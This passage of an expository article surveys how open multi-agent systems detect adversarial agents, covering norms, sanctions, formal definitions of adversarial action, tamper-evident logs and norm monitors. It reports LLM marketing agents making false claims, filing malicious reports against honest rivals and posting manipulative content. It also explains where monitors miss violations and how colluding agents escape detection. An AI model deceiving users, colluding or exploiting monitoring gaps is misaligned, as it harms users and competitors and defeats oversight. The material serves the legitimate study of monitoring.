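# Detecting adversarial behaviour in open multi-agent systems: peer monitoring and dedicated norm-maintenance agents

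## Open agent systems, norms and who does the watching

An open multi-agent system is a group of software agents, built by different parties, that act in a shared environment and may join or leave it. Each agent serves its own owner. Some agents will seriously harm the others, so the system needs a way to notice harmful conduct and respond to it. Ordinary agents can watch one another for such conduct, which is called peer monitoring, or the system can use dedicated monitors, which are agents or components that exist for that purpose.

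One example is a social media platform on which rival firms run marketing agents. Each agent promotes one firm's product and does better when more users respond to its posts. An agent selling an ordinary kettle can draw attention away from honest agents by claiming that the kettle boils twice as fast as any other, or by inventing a satisfied customer. Its owner gains, the honest firms lose, and users get a feed they cannot rely on. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated such a platform with agents controlled by large language models. Simulated users voted for the posts they preferred, and an agent's reward was its number of votes. The platform prohibited deceptive claims and let agents report one another, but some agents used reports to harm honest competitors.

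Agents with different owners already interact outside simulations. Ye and Steinhardt point to marketing agents that compete for engagement on social media, and to MoltBook, a platform where users deploy personal agents that interact with other people's agents. They also cite Riegler and Gautam, who found agents on MoltBook posting manipulative content to win upvotes from their peers. Their source for the marketing agents is HubSpot, which sells marketing software, so it is better evidence that the practice exists than of how widespread it is.

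### Why the designer cannot build good conduct in

The operator writes the platform, but the firms write the agents. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) describes what the operator has to expect from such agents. They decide for themselves whether to follow a rule, and they come and go at will. The system can't control their motives or internal reasoning, and they may be malicious or incompetent. They also act for different principals (the people or organisations they represent), whose goals may conflict.

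The operator can put the rules in every agent's instructions. Ye and Steinhardt did this, but agents whose models had trained on bad advice and insecure code still broke the rules far more often than the control agents. The operator's instructions are one of several influences on an agent, and the operator did not choose the agent's model or goal.

A more ambitious remedy is mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets the rules of an interaction so that participants who pursue their own gain still produce a good collective result. In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička acknowledged the method's spectacular results but objected that it works mainly in static environments for which someone has tuned the mechanism. They argued that existing mechanisms could not fully handle the agents in an open system, which have limited reasoning power,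 behave strategically and keep some of their knowledge private. They also objected that explicit rules and trust scores rely on agents recognising undesirable behaviour in every context, and that rules must change with the system or they begin to reduce the efficiency they should protect. For instance, a marketing platform might ban invented customer reviews and then find that its agents have switched to invented laboratory tests.

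Weak identity makes norms harder to enforce. Noriega and colleagues treat identification as a precondition for regulating anyone, since an operator that cannot tell who is who has no basis for deciding who disobeyed. Providing an account with a login is easy, but tying that account to a particular firm or person outside the system is much harder. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) notes that fines may be impossible to levy, because an agent that owes one can leave and rejoin under a different identity.

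### Norms, violations and sanctions

A norm is a shared rule about what agents may, must or must not do. By definition, agents are able to break it. Noriega and colleagues argue that a constraint agents could not violate would look more like a law of physics than a norm.

Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, give a compact formal version. They write a norm as a triple

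$$\langle \textit{deontic}, \textit{condition}, \textit{action} \rangle,$$

where the deontic part is either an obligation (O) or a prohibition (P), the condition describes the situations in which the norm applies, and the action is what the norm controls. Their running example has three robots serving six offices. To avoid collisions, no robot may enter an occupied office:

$$\langle P,\; in(R_1, L_2),\; move(R_2, L_1, L_2) \rangle.$$

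The norm forbids a robot $R_2$ to move from any office $L_1$ to office $L_2$ while another robot $R_1$ is there. An agent violates a prohibition by performing the forbidden action while the condition holds, and violates an obligation by failing to perform the required action. Anything that no norm mentions is permitted.

The marketing rule has the same form, with "the post promotes a product" as the condition and "make a false claim about it" as the forbidden action. It is much harder to apply, because a monitor cannot tell from the text of a post whether a kettle boils in two minutes, as it can tell from a corridor camera whether a robot moved. An agent that violates a rule is also not necessarily to blame, since it may have repeated a figure that its owner supplied in error.

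A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent for breaking a norm. Noriega and colleagues distinguish sanctions that compensate the victim from sanctions that deter future violations, and a system can use both. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre warn that a sanction can be too light to motivate anyone, or so heavy that an agent that has already incurred it has no reason to refrain from further violations. Exclusion, which removes the agent from the system or has everyone refuse to deal with it, avoids the second problem only if the agent stays excluded.

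### Regimentation and enforcement

There are two basic ways to give a norm effect, and Noriega and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with first drawing the distinction in this technical setting. *Regimentation* makes the unwanted act impossible. *Enforcement* leaves the act possible, detects it when it happens and penalises it, so that agents have a reason to choose otherwise. (Under strict regimentation the rule is no longer a norm in the sense above, although the literature goes on speaking of "regimented norms".)

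Regimentation can prevent only what the system controls. A bank's software can guarantee that no account goes below zero, because the balance exists only inside the software, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Likewise, the operator of a marketing platform can cap posts per hour and refuse posts from agents without an account, but the facts about the kettle are outside the platform, so the operator has to rely on enforcement to deal with false claims about it.

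Even where regimentation is possible, it has drawbacks. Grossi and colleagues report the usual view that it makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Their example is a rule against throwing a six with a die. The only way to regiment the rule in advance is to forbid throwing the die at all. They propose a more flexible variant in which the system allows the throw and undoes it if a six comes up. Alechina and colleagues describe a similar approach for a site where agents post content. Another agent checks a submission before it appears, and the site discards it if it breaks a norm. This protects the audience from the harm but still requires someone to check the post.

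Traditionally, a *normative organisation* does the watching. Alechina and colleagues describe it as a component of the system that continuously monitors agents' actions and either prevents those that would violate a norm or penalises the agents responsible. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* presents a programming language for components that combine monitoring, regimenting and sanctioning. Ordinary electronic commerce works in much the same way. eBay, for example, both sets and enforces the rules of its marketplace.

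The objection to a separate component is that it may add significant overhead in a system with many agents. Rehák and colleagues raise a similar concern, drawing on the economics of crime, where Gary Becker counted the expense of law enforcement as part of the cost of crime. By the same reasoning, a monitor that prevents little harm and uses a lot of computation leaves the system worse off than no monitor. Alechina and colleagues would spread the checking among the agents that use the system and pay them in tokens. This removes the need for a separate monitor, but each check still uses some of the checking agent's resources.

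### The 2005 proposal

Rehák and colleagues, who worked at the Czech Technical University in Prague, started from the idea that even a system with careful mechanisms and sensible norms can become inefficient or stop working when its membership or environment changes, or when its agents learn to exploit the rules. They proposed that agents continuously monitor their own and each other's behaviour to detect potentially adversarial actions, which are roughly actions that seriously harm the group for little or no benefit to the actor. The system can then respond by changing its protocols (the set patterns by which agents interact) or its norms, or by cutting off the adversarial agents completely.

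Changing a norm assumes a fault in the rules that other agents would eventually exploit too, whereas excluding an agent assumes the fault lies in that agent. Rehák and colleagues give no criterion for choosing between these responses and do not say who would carry out the exclusion.

The 2005 proposal allows either peers or dedicated agents to detect adversarial behaviour. Unusually, the dedicated agents would implement "not the norm enforcement, but norm creation and maintenance". The normative organisation catches and penalises violations of its existing rules, whereas these agents would watch to find out where the rules are failing. This fits an earlier remark in the same paper that the definition of an adversarial action provides feedback for updating the norms as the environment changes. An agent that only checks conduct against existing rules would miss an action that does great harm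 without breaking any of them.

The proposal takes up only a few sentences of the paper's conclusion. The rest of the paper defines adversarial behaviour and applies the definition to agents joining a coalition, and Rehák and colleagues did not build or test the monitoring process there. The final report on the same research project, *Advanced Agent Methods in an Adversarial Environment* (Pechoucek, 2005), goes somewhat further. It repeats the call for continuous monitoring and describes a trust model that the team did implement. Each agent learns from the results of past cooperation how far to trust each of the others, and uses this to avoid untrustworthy partners. A modest form of the peer option therefore existed in 2005, in which each agent protected itself without any collective decision to exclude anyone. The report mentions using models of adversarial behaviour to create norms only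 as "a valid option for future research".

The team's follow-up, *Towards formal model of adversarial action in multi-agent systems* (2006), describes detecting and preventing adversarial action as "severely domain dependent" and a general solution as hard to find. This makes it unlikely that one detector would work in every domain, whether installed in the peers or in a dedicated agent. Adversarial behaviour among marketing agents will not look much like adversarial behaviour among aircraft avoiding a collision, which is one of the project's own examples.

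### Observing, judging and revising

Watching in an open agent system covers at least three jobs. Observing is gathering evidence of what agents have done. Judging and sanctioning is deciding whether the evidence shows a violation and who committed it, then imposing a penalty. Revising is changing the norms themselves. A system can give each job to peers or to a dedicated agent, and can choose differently for each.

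Existing designs divide the work of norm maintenance in different ways. Criado and Such study a single dedicated monitor that has to find violations from a partial record of actions, and they leave enforcement out of scope. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, peers observe and report, a central mechanism determines the penalty, and the norms stay fixed. In the simplest version of their mechanism, however, any report leads to the immediate removal of the accused agent, so the reporting agent is in effect also the judge.

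Alechina and colleagues also let peers observe, but they assume that a peer who finds a violation can supply evidence that takes negligible time to check, which leaves almost nothing to judge. This assumption is reasonable for a copied image, but much less so for a misleading comparison between two kettles. Rehák and colleagues expected trouble with such judgements because agents will not all agree on what caused a shared loss.

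Revising norms requires more evidence than a record of violations. Noriega and colleagues note that a population can comply fully with its norms and still do worse than it could, because the norms are excessive or badly chosen. Detecting this requires comparing how the whole system performs with how it might perform under other rules, and a marketing agent that sees only its own votes and a few competitors' posts has too little information to do that well. This is the best argument for giving the job to a dedicated agent, but that agent need not make the final decision. Grossi and colleagues describe a system that detects frequent violations of a norm and suggests a change, after which the agents vote on whether to retract or amend the norm.

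These mixed designs make the jobs depend on one another. Suppose the marketing agents report violations, a dedicated judge rules on the reports, and a separate agent rewrites the norms based on the rulings. If one firm's agent files enough false complaints about honest price comparisons and the judge upholds them, the firm might get a competitor removed, and the agent that maintains the norms could also end up prohibiting price comparisons for everyone.

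## What makes an action adversarial

Two marketing agents that compete for the same users have opposed goals, and each takes votes from the other whenever it does its job well. A definition of adversarial action has to separate this ordinary rivalry from conduct that the system should stop. Rehák and colleagues found that researchers working on game-playing programs defined adversaries as agents with opposite goals. This definition suits Go, where one player wins only if the other loses, but not open systems, where agents usually share some goals and may be hostile only over one issue or for a short time. Researchers in mechanism design had counted an agent as adversarial if its goals could not be described by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. They assumed that such agents were irrational, so their definition excludes agents that do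 harm because they benefit from it.

Rehák and colleagues based their definition of adversarial action on waste, meaning harm that brings the actor little or no gain. They took the idea from research on war and crime.

### Waste in war and crime

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides suffer losses from fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30$ dollars to each side on average, so both do better under any split that leaves each of them more than $30. Fighting destroys $40 that they could have shared. Fearon argues that rational states fight anyway because they have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they cannot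 commit to keeping a bargain. He also considers stakes that can't be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing.

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, measured the net damage from a number of offences $O$ as the harm to society minus the gain to offenders:

$$D(O) = H(O) - G(O).$$

In his account, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. Criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, but not necessarily in their basic motives. Rehák and colleagues drew on both accounts and on the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, who define aggression as an action that imposes a net cost on society.

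### The 2005 definitions

The model is a single round in which all agents choose an action at the same moment. The actions together produce an outcome $o$, which is worth $u_A(o)$ to agent $A$, $u_B(o)$ to agent $B$, and so on. Social welfare is the sum

$$u(o) = u_A(o) + u_B(o) + u_C(o) + \dots$$

For agent $A$, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

- a *cooperative* action makes social welfare $u$ as large as possible;
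- a *self-interested* action makes $A$'s own utility $u_A$ as large as possible;
- a *competitive* action makes $u_A$ as large as possible among the actions that do not lower $u$.

An action $a_A^{adv}$ is *adversarial* if $A$ had some other action $a_A^{i}$ such that

$$u(a_A^{adv}, a_B, \dots) \ll u(a_A^{i}, a_B, \dots) \quad\text{and}\quad u_A(a_A^{adv}, a_B, \dots) \lesssim u_A(a_A^{i}, a_B, \dots).$$

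The first condition means that the action leaves social welfare much lower than the alternative would have. The second means that the action benefits the actor less than the alternative would have, or only slightly more. An agent with no alternative does not act adversarially, however much harm it does.

Suppose a marketing agent can publish one of three posts. Post $x$ is an honest advertisement. Post $y$ adds an invented claim that wins hardly any extra votes but puts many users off all advertisements. Post $z$ is so crude that it also damages the agent's own product.

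| Post | Pays the actor | Pays the others | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| $y$ | 10.2 | 10 | 20.2 |
| $z$ | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Post $x$ is cooperative. Post $y$ is adversarial because, compared with $x$, it lowers the others' payoff by 30 and raises the actor's by only 0.2. It is also self-interested, because no other post gives the actor a higher payoff. Rehák and colleagues call an action with both properties *rationally adversarial*. Post $z$ is *irrationally adversarial* because it leaves both the others and the actor worse off.

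Whether $x$ is also competitive depends on the baseline used to judge if it lowers welfare. The 2005 paper gives none. In the project's final report, Pechoucek uses the welfare the community would have if the actor did nothing or were absent. If the others would have had 40 on their own, $x$ raises welfare to 50 and is competitive as well as cooperative.

Fearon's argument about bargaining applies if agents can pay one another. The others could offer the actor 1 to publish $x$ instead of $y$, which would leave it with 11 and them with 39, so everyone would gain. Without payments, the actor has no reason to give up its extra 0.2. But a standing offer of this kind rewards agents for finding harmful things they could refrain from doing.

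An adversarial action is *intentional* if the agent knows, given what it expects the others to do, that a much less harmful alternative would serve it about as well. Otherwise it is unintentional, perhaps because the agent has too little information or computing power. *MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2025) gives the example of two warehouse robots that each plan an efficient route and end up blocking each other.

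An *adversarial agent* is one that has performed at least one adversarial action in the past. This standard is severe because a single unintentional mistake marks an agent permanently. Rehák and colleagues mention that one could limit the definition to a period of time or to conduct towards a particular group. Any system that excludes adversarial agents would need some such limit.

### Falling welfare without an adversary

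Rehák and colleagues claim that a decrease in social welfare implies adversarial behaviour somewhere in the community. If that were true, a monitor could track total welfare alone and look for an adversarial agent whenever it fell.

The claim is false. Suppose the agent has only two options, $x$ and a new post $w$, which gives it a payoff of 30 and the others 5. Post $w$ might be a lie about the kettle that greatly increases sales. It brings social welfare to 35, which is less than the 50 from $x$ and less than the 40 that the others would have had without the agent. But $w$ is self-interested rather than adversarial, because choosing $x$ would reduce the agent's payoff by two-thirds.

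The published proof covers only cooperative, competitive and adversarial actions. Its argument is that no combination of cooperative and competitive actions can lower welfare, so any fall must come from an adversarial action. Post $w$ belongs to none of these types. It is odd that the proof omits self-interested actions, since the same paper defines them separately and states that total utility may fall even when every agent optimises locally.

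In the final report, Pechoucek reversed the claim, so that only an *unnecessary* decrease in welfare implies adversarial behaviour. The report still contains the old three-type proof, which supports the claim he had withdrawn. The revision doesn't deal with $w$ either, because the agent could have published $x$ and the loss was in that sense unnecessary. If "unnecessary" means that the actor could have avoided the decrease while giving up almost nothing, the new claim does little more than restate the definition.

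Both versions correctly add that adversarial behaviour need not lower total welfare over time, because other agents' actions may offset the loss. A monitor that watches only total welfare would therefore raise false alarms and miss offenders.

### Harm that pays

Post $w$ also shows that the 2005 definition is narrower than its sources. Compared with $x$, $w$ leaves the others 35 worse off and the actor 20 better off. By Becker's measure that is a net damage of 15, so he would readily treat it as a crime. The 2005 definition does not count it as adversarial, because the actor's profit is large.

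Pechoucek's report contains a second version that would catch some profitable harm. It requires the loss of welfare to be much larger than the actor's gain:

$$u(a_A^{i}, \dots) - u(a_A^{adv}, \dots) \gg u_A(a_A^{adv}, \dots) - u_A(a_A^{i}, \dots).$$

The report describes the 2005 wording as a paraphrase with a similar meaning, but the two wordings can classify the same action differently. For example, a post that benefits its author by 30 and harms the others by 1,000 gives the author 20 more than $x$ does and leaves welfare 1,020 lower. It is adversarial under the version that compares loss with gain, but not under the 2005 version, because 30 is far more than the 10 the author gets from $x$. Comparing loss with gain is the better test, although it still doesn't classify $w$ as adversarial.

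The difference matters for deterrence. An agent that cares only about its average payoff will give up $y$ for $x$ if the expected penalty exceeds 0.2. If a monitor catches one offence in ten, a penalty slightly above 2 is enough to deter $y$, but deterring $w$ would take a penalty above 200. The 2005 definition therefore covers the harmful actions that are easiest to deter and omits many that require much larger penalties. *A Study of Malicious Agents in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Winoto and Tang, 2008) applies the economics of crime more directly. Its malicious agents maximise their utilities through illegal actions, a description that fits post $w$ well.

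Adding up the agents' utilities also hides harm that moves value from one agent to another. If users cast a fixed number of votes, a lie that moves 20 votes from an honest agent to the liar leaves the agents' total unchanged. The deceived users have lost something, but the total does not include them unless the designer counts them as agents. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain always equals the other's loss, no action would be adversarial by this measure. Zuckerman, Kraus and colleagues work in that setting and define an adversarial environment by the agents' mental states instead of by lost welfare.

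### Joining a coalition

Rehák and colleagues apply their definition to an agent $A$ that tries to join a coalition $C$, a group of agents that work together for a time. They compare the payoffs with and without $A$ as a member. Write $mu(A)$ for the change in $A$'s own payoff and $mu(C)$ for the change in the coalition's collective payoff. The agent is adversarial if it tries to join when

$$mu(A) \lesssim 0 \quad\text{and}\quad mu(C) \ll 0.$$

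For instance, several firms' agents might run a joint campaign worth 100. A new agent would earn 5 alone and 5.1 as a member, but its reputation for false claims would reduce the campaign's value by 40. Because the agent would gain 0.1 by joining, its attempt to join is rationally adversarial.

A coalition can also do badly without any adversary. Suppose one newcomer would raise the campaign's value to 105 and another to 160, but the second will not join once the first is a member. If the first joins before the second, the campaign's value stays at 105. Nobody has harmed the coalition, so a monitor looking for adversarial entrants would find nothing wrong.

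The paper describes the main advantage of this version as providing a measure on which to base detection. It notes that the necessary experience is hard to gather and suggests borrowing from existing work on trust. One component of trust is an agent's willingness to cooperate, which the paper treats as the complement of adversariality. If willingness runs from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 would suggest adversariality of 0.2. However, an overall trust score also reflects capability. A clumsy agent that spoils every campaign it joins will get a low score even if it has no ill will, and a monitor that treats the score as a measure of hostility will accuse it unfairly.

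### Obstacles to using the definition

To apply the definition directly, a monitor would need to know what an action was worth to the actor, what the alternatives would have been worth, and how each would have affected everyone else, but agents' utilities are private. Rehák and colleagues reply that agents can usually estimate one another's actions and the effects of different outcomes. In a dispute, though, many of the estimates will come from agents with a stake in the result. An agent accused of publishing $y$ can clear itself by convincing the monitor that the post earned it 30 instead of 10.2, and its rivals have a similar reason to exaggerate their losses. In Fearon's account, states misrepresent their strength for much the same reason, to get a better deal.

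Behaviour also often fails to show whether an agent is adversarial. Pechoucek describes two drones on a collision course, a small one that can turn aside easily and a large one that can't do so as easily. A cooperative small drone turns. A competitive, self-interested or adversarial one would rather the large drone turned, but only the adversarial one would rather collide than turn. If the large drone gives way, all three behave the same way and fly straight on.

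Ružejnikov and Guy assume that no agent knows another's rewards, and they offer a partial test. Two agents can be deliberately adversarial towards each other only if, in some situations, the outcome matters to both. If their goals never overlap like this, a monitor can rule out deliberate sabotage. However, an overlap doesn't prove sabotage, and a monitor using this test could clear almost no agents on a platform where rival firms compete for the same users.

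The definition also lacks thresholds. On a payoff of 10, a gain of 0.2 is clearly small and a gain of 20 clearly isn't, but the 2005 paper gives no rule for a gain of 2.

Harm with shared causes is even harder to classify. Suppose users leave a platform when they see more than 60 advertisements an hour, and two agents each post 40 although each could post 20 and be almost no worse off. Either agent could have prevented the loss by cutting back, so both acted adversarially. If a third agent also posts 40, users would still see 80 even if one of the three stopped completely. The users still leave, but none of the agents acted adversarially, because none could have kept them by cutting back alone.

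Long-term planning causes a similar problem. Some agents may accept a loss now to move the system towards a better state later, and Rehák and colleagues warn that agents with less foresight may mistake this for hostility. For example, a marketing agent that blocks a profitable but misleading joint campaign loses its partners votes this week but may save their reputation next month. The 2005 paper includes expected future profits in an agent's utility, which helps to clear such an agent if the monitor can foresee the benefit. But the same rule helps to clear an agent that ruins its competitors now to dominate the market later, since a large future profit counts as a good enough motive.

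The 2006 follow-up, *Towards formal model of adversarial action in multi-agent systems*, acknowledges that the utility-based model has "important drawbacks".

### Stated norms as a substitute

A monitor can avoid most of these questions by checking conduct against stated norms. Criado and Such's monitor has to detect whether a robot moved into an occupied office, but not work out what the move was worth to anyone. A rule against false claims covers both $w$ and $y$, regardless of how much the agent gained by lying. Norms can also settle in advance who is responsible for a shared loss. Under a limit of 20 posts an hour, all three agents in the example above clearly break the rule, and the users stay if the agents keep to it.

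Norms also help agents avoid accidental harm. Rehák and colleagues point out that shared norms make it easier to predict what others will do, and that a lack of them is a possible cause of unintentional adversarial action.

The drawback is that the monitor now detects disobedience, which is only loosely related to harm. Becker treats crimes as a subset of the activities that harm other people, so some harmful conduct is always legal. Before there was a limit on posts, the three agents could have driven away every user without breaking a rule. Violations can also be harmless, as when an agent exceeds the limit during a quiet hour to warn customers that its kettle overheats. Becker's model allows for this, since an additional offence can benefit the offender more than it harms everyone else.

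Fleury's *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* summarises Becker's position as being that the only purpose of criminal law and its enforcement should be to minimise society's loss. On that view, a monitor should let the kettle warning pass. But if the monitor has to estimate the harm done by every violation before acting, it needs the same private utilities that made the 2005 definition so hard to apply. It is more practical for the designer to estimate the harm of a whole class of actions when writing the norm, and to include exceptions for cases such as safety warnings. The designer then needs only a rough idea of how much harm excessive posting usually does, and the monitor can count posts.

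## What a monitor can observe and infer

A monitor can easily check a limit of 20 posts an hour only if it has a complete and genuine list of posts. An agent that posted 40 times may deny half of the posts, claim that a rival made them under its name, or show different lists to different observers. The monitor therefore needs a record that the accused agent cannot plausibly dispute before reaching a verdict, and it must infer whatever the record leaves out.

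### Records that agents cannot rewrite

Monitoring usually starts with a digital signature, a code that an agent computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check the code, but only the holder of the key can produce it. In the content-posting site that Alechina and colleagues describe, agents sign everything they submit. The signature identifies the author and counts as the author's statement that the post obeys the norms. Signing is separate from enforcement, so systems with different norms can share infrastructure.

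Signatures don't stop an agent from hiding messages or giving two observers different histories. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that deals with both problems for networks of computers under different owners. Each computer, or node, keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Every entry has a hash, a short fingerprint that also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

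$$h_k = H\big(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ denotes concatenation, and $s_k$, $t_k$ and $c_k$ are the number, type and content of entry $k$. If a node alters an old entry, that entry's hash and all later hashes change.

A node signs its latest hash and sends it with each message, and the recipient replies with a signed hash from its own log. Each side then has proof that the other recorded the exchange. A node could still keep two logs and show them to different partners. To prevent this, nodes pass the signed hashes they receive to the sender's *witnesses*, a small group of nodes that check it. The witnesses ask the sender for a single log that matches all the hashes, which a node with two logs cannot supply.

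The witnesses also replay the log by feeding the recorded inputs into a copy of the software the node should be running and comparing the outputs. A mismatch is proof of a fault, and any node can verify it. A node that fails to answer is only *suspected*, since the network may be slow, and it can clear itself by answering. Under the paper's assumptions, the system never produces proof of a fault against a node that followed the rules. This guarantee is valuable when the accuser may be a business rival.

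Both peers and dedicated monitors can use such logs. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest using dedicated machines as witnesses when one organisation oversees the system, and randomly chosen participants in a peer-to-peer network. When the monitor is dedicated, the logs also let agents check its accusations for themselves.

The protection requires much more network traffic and computation. In a test using a day's traffic from an email service with 25 users, five witnesses per node raised average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. File servers with two witnesses each fell to about a third of their normal capacity, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email service could grow to about 130 nodes if up to 10% were faulty and the witnesses had to catch every detectable fault. If a one-in-a-million chance of missing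 a fault was acceptable, the estimate rose to over 10,000 nodes.

Replay would not work well for marketing agents. It requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, whereas language models usually generate text partly at random. Logging the random choices would help, but the witnesses would also need the firm's model and instructions, which the firm has good reason to keep from competitors. Even a successful replay would show only that the agent behaved as its owner intended, which may include lying. It would be better to keep the log and check it against written rules, an option Haeberlen and colleagues mention for other systems.

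A log that nobody can alter may still contain false statements. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The station's log proves that it sent the report, but a monitor needs data from another station or a satellite image to show that the report is false.

Honest nodes also cannot expose a node that breaks the rules only in messages to an accomplice, provided the accomplice behaves properly towards everyone else. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults of little practical relevance because the offenders look correct to everyone else. That is less reassuring on a marketing platform, where two agents could privately agree to file complaints against the same competitor. Each complaint might look legitimate, and only the agreement would show that the agents were acting together.

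### Inferring actions that nobody saw

A monitor can sometimes infer actions it missed from those it saw. Criado and Such illustrate this with an example of three robots that are forbidden to enter occupied offices. The monitor knows the floor plan and where each robot starts, but only some corridors have cameras.

Robots $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ start in offices $a$, $d$ and $e$. In the first step, a camera records $r_1$ moving from $a$ to $b$, while the other two robots move out of sight. In the second step, a camera records $r_3$ leaving $a$, so $r_3$ must have entered $a$ during the first step. Office $a$ was occupied when that step began, so $r_3$ broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an *identified* violation, because the monitor can determine which forbidden action took place.

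Robot $r_2$ started in $d$, whose only corridors lead to $a$ and $e$. Both offices were occupied, so $r_2$ broke the norm whichever way it went. This is a *discovered* violation, because the monitor knows that an offence occurred but not which one. Without these inferences, the monitor would have missed both offences.

The two robots do not deserve the same treatment, because $r_3$ could have gone to the empty office $f$, but $r_2$ had no lawful move, since every robot in the model has to move at each step. Criado and Such point out that cases like that of $r_2$ can help to detect badly designed norms, although an agent may have put itself in that position. For example, a driver may overtake legally and then be able to finish only by speeding. An agent that maintains norms could therefore use discovered violations even if nobody imposed a sanction for them.

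The method comes in two versions. *Full reconstruction* lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the evidence and accepts only the actions that appear in all of them. With ten unseen robots and three possible moves for each, there could be $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. *Approximate reconstruction* considers each robot separately, so it would have only 30 moves to check, but it can miss conclusions that depend on how actions fit together. Criado and Such give worst-case costs of

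$$O\big(|Ag|^{|D| \times I_D}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad O\big(|Ag|^2 \times |D| \times I_D\big)$$

for the full and approximate versions, where $|Ag|$ is the number of agents, $|D|$ the number of types of action, and $I_D$ the largest number of ways to carry out one type.

The approximate version was tested in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. Each simulation ran for 100 steps and was repeated 100 times. The table gives the percentage of violations that each monitor detected.

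| Corridors with cameras | Monitor using only observed actions | Approximate reconstruction: identified | Approximate reconstruction: also discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Full reconstruction was too slow for most of these buildings. In small buildings with cameras in 40% of corridors, it found 68% of violations, while the approximate version identified 67% and discovered another 5%. In randomly generated systems with several norms and interdependent actions, full reconstruction outperformed the approximate version by an average of 18%.

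These detection rates are probably higher than the method would achieve against an adversary, because the robots chose their moves at random. A robot trying to break the norm would learn where the cameras were and use the other corridors. The monitor also needs to know every action a robot could have taken, which is realistic for movement between six offices but not for an agent that can write any sentence.

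A monitor can infer some marketing offences from the evidence they leave. If only 100 users were online, each with one vote, and a post received 150 votes, at least 50 were fraudulent, even if nobody saw who cast them. Criado and Such make a similar point about black markets, where the authorities cannot see the sales but can detect the money laundering that follows.

The type of norm also determines what a monitor can prove from an incomplete record. One observed action can prove that an agent broke a prohibition, but the monitor must know every action to be sure that nobody broke it. For an obligation, one observation can prove that an agent complied, while not seeing the required action proves a violation only if the record is complete.

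The operator can also improve the record. Criado's *A Practical Resource-Constrained Norm Monitor* proposes a monitor that chooses which resources to deploy by weighing their cost against their value for monitoring. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, analyses different types of monitor. According to Criado and Such, it combines monitors to detect what one alone would miss. Peers could supply such partial views, since each sees its own dealings. Criado and Such say the main drawback of peer monitoring is that the agents' programmers have to build it in. On a marketing platform, those programmers work for the competing firms.

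### Weakening a norm until the monitor can check it

When a monitor cannot fully check a norm, the operator can replace the norm with a weaker one that the monitor can fully check, rather than try to infer more from the evidence. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) take this approach in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*.

Their example is a road with a speed limit of 60 mph, on which cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. A driver going faster than that is certainly breaking the limit, but any other driver may be doing a lawful 60 or an unlawful 70. The approximated norm therefore forbids only speeds above 70, so that nobody is fined for doing 60, although drivers doing 70 also go unpunished.

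The general method treats a monitor as a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about the state of the system. Each possible combination of answers, $\theta$, covers all the states that look the same to the monitor. Any description $\varphi$, such as "the car is speeding", then has two approximations:

- $\varphi^-$ covers the combinations $\theta$ for which $\varphi$ is certainly true;
- $\varphi^+$ covers the combinations $\theta$ for which $\varphi$ could be true.

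A prohibition in this system has a condition $c$ that brings it into force, a forbidden state $\varphi$ and a deadline $d$ after which it lapses. An obligation has a required state $\varphi$ that the agent must reach by the deadline. The method replaces them as follows:

$$(c, P(\varphi), d) \rightarrow (c^-, P(\varphi^-), d^+), \qquad (c, O(\varphi), d) \rightarrow (c^-, O(\varphi^+), d^-).$$

The new prohibition starts only when the condition certainly holds, covers only states that are certainly forbidden, and ends as soon as the deadline could have passed. Anything that might count as compliance satisfies the new obligation. Every uncertainty counts in the agent's favour. Alechina, Dastani and Logan prove that any other norm the monitor can fully check without false accusations would miss at least as many violations.

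The calculation becomes slow as the number of questions grows, because 20 questions allow more than a million combinations of answers. The paper shows that the problem is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption, so a much faster general method is unlikely. But the designer can do the calculation when writing the norm, so it doesn't delay the monitor while the system runs.

On the marketing platform, a ban on invented customer reviews could become a ban on reviews that cite an order number missing from the seller's records. The monitor could check every case, but a firm could still attach a real order number to an invented review. This is a serious weakness when agents are self-interested. Alechina, Dastani and Logan argue that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But publishing the approximation also lets dishonest agents see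 exactly which violations the monitor will miss.

Criado and Such object that some norms cannot be changed. A trading site such as eBay cannot rewrite trading law to suit its monitors. Its operator can still enforce the weaker rule, but has to accept that some illegal conduct will go unpunished.

### Why most flags can be wrong

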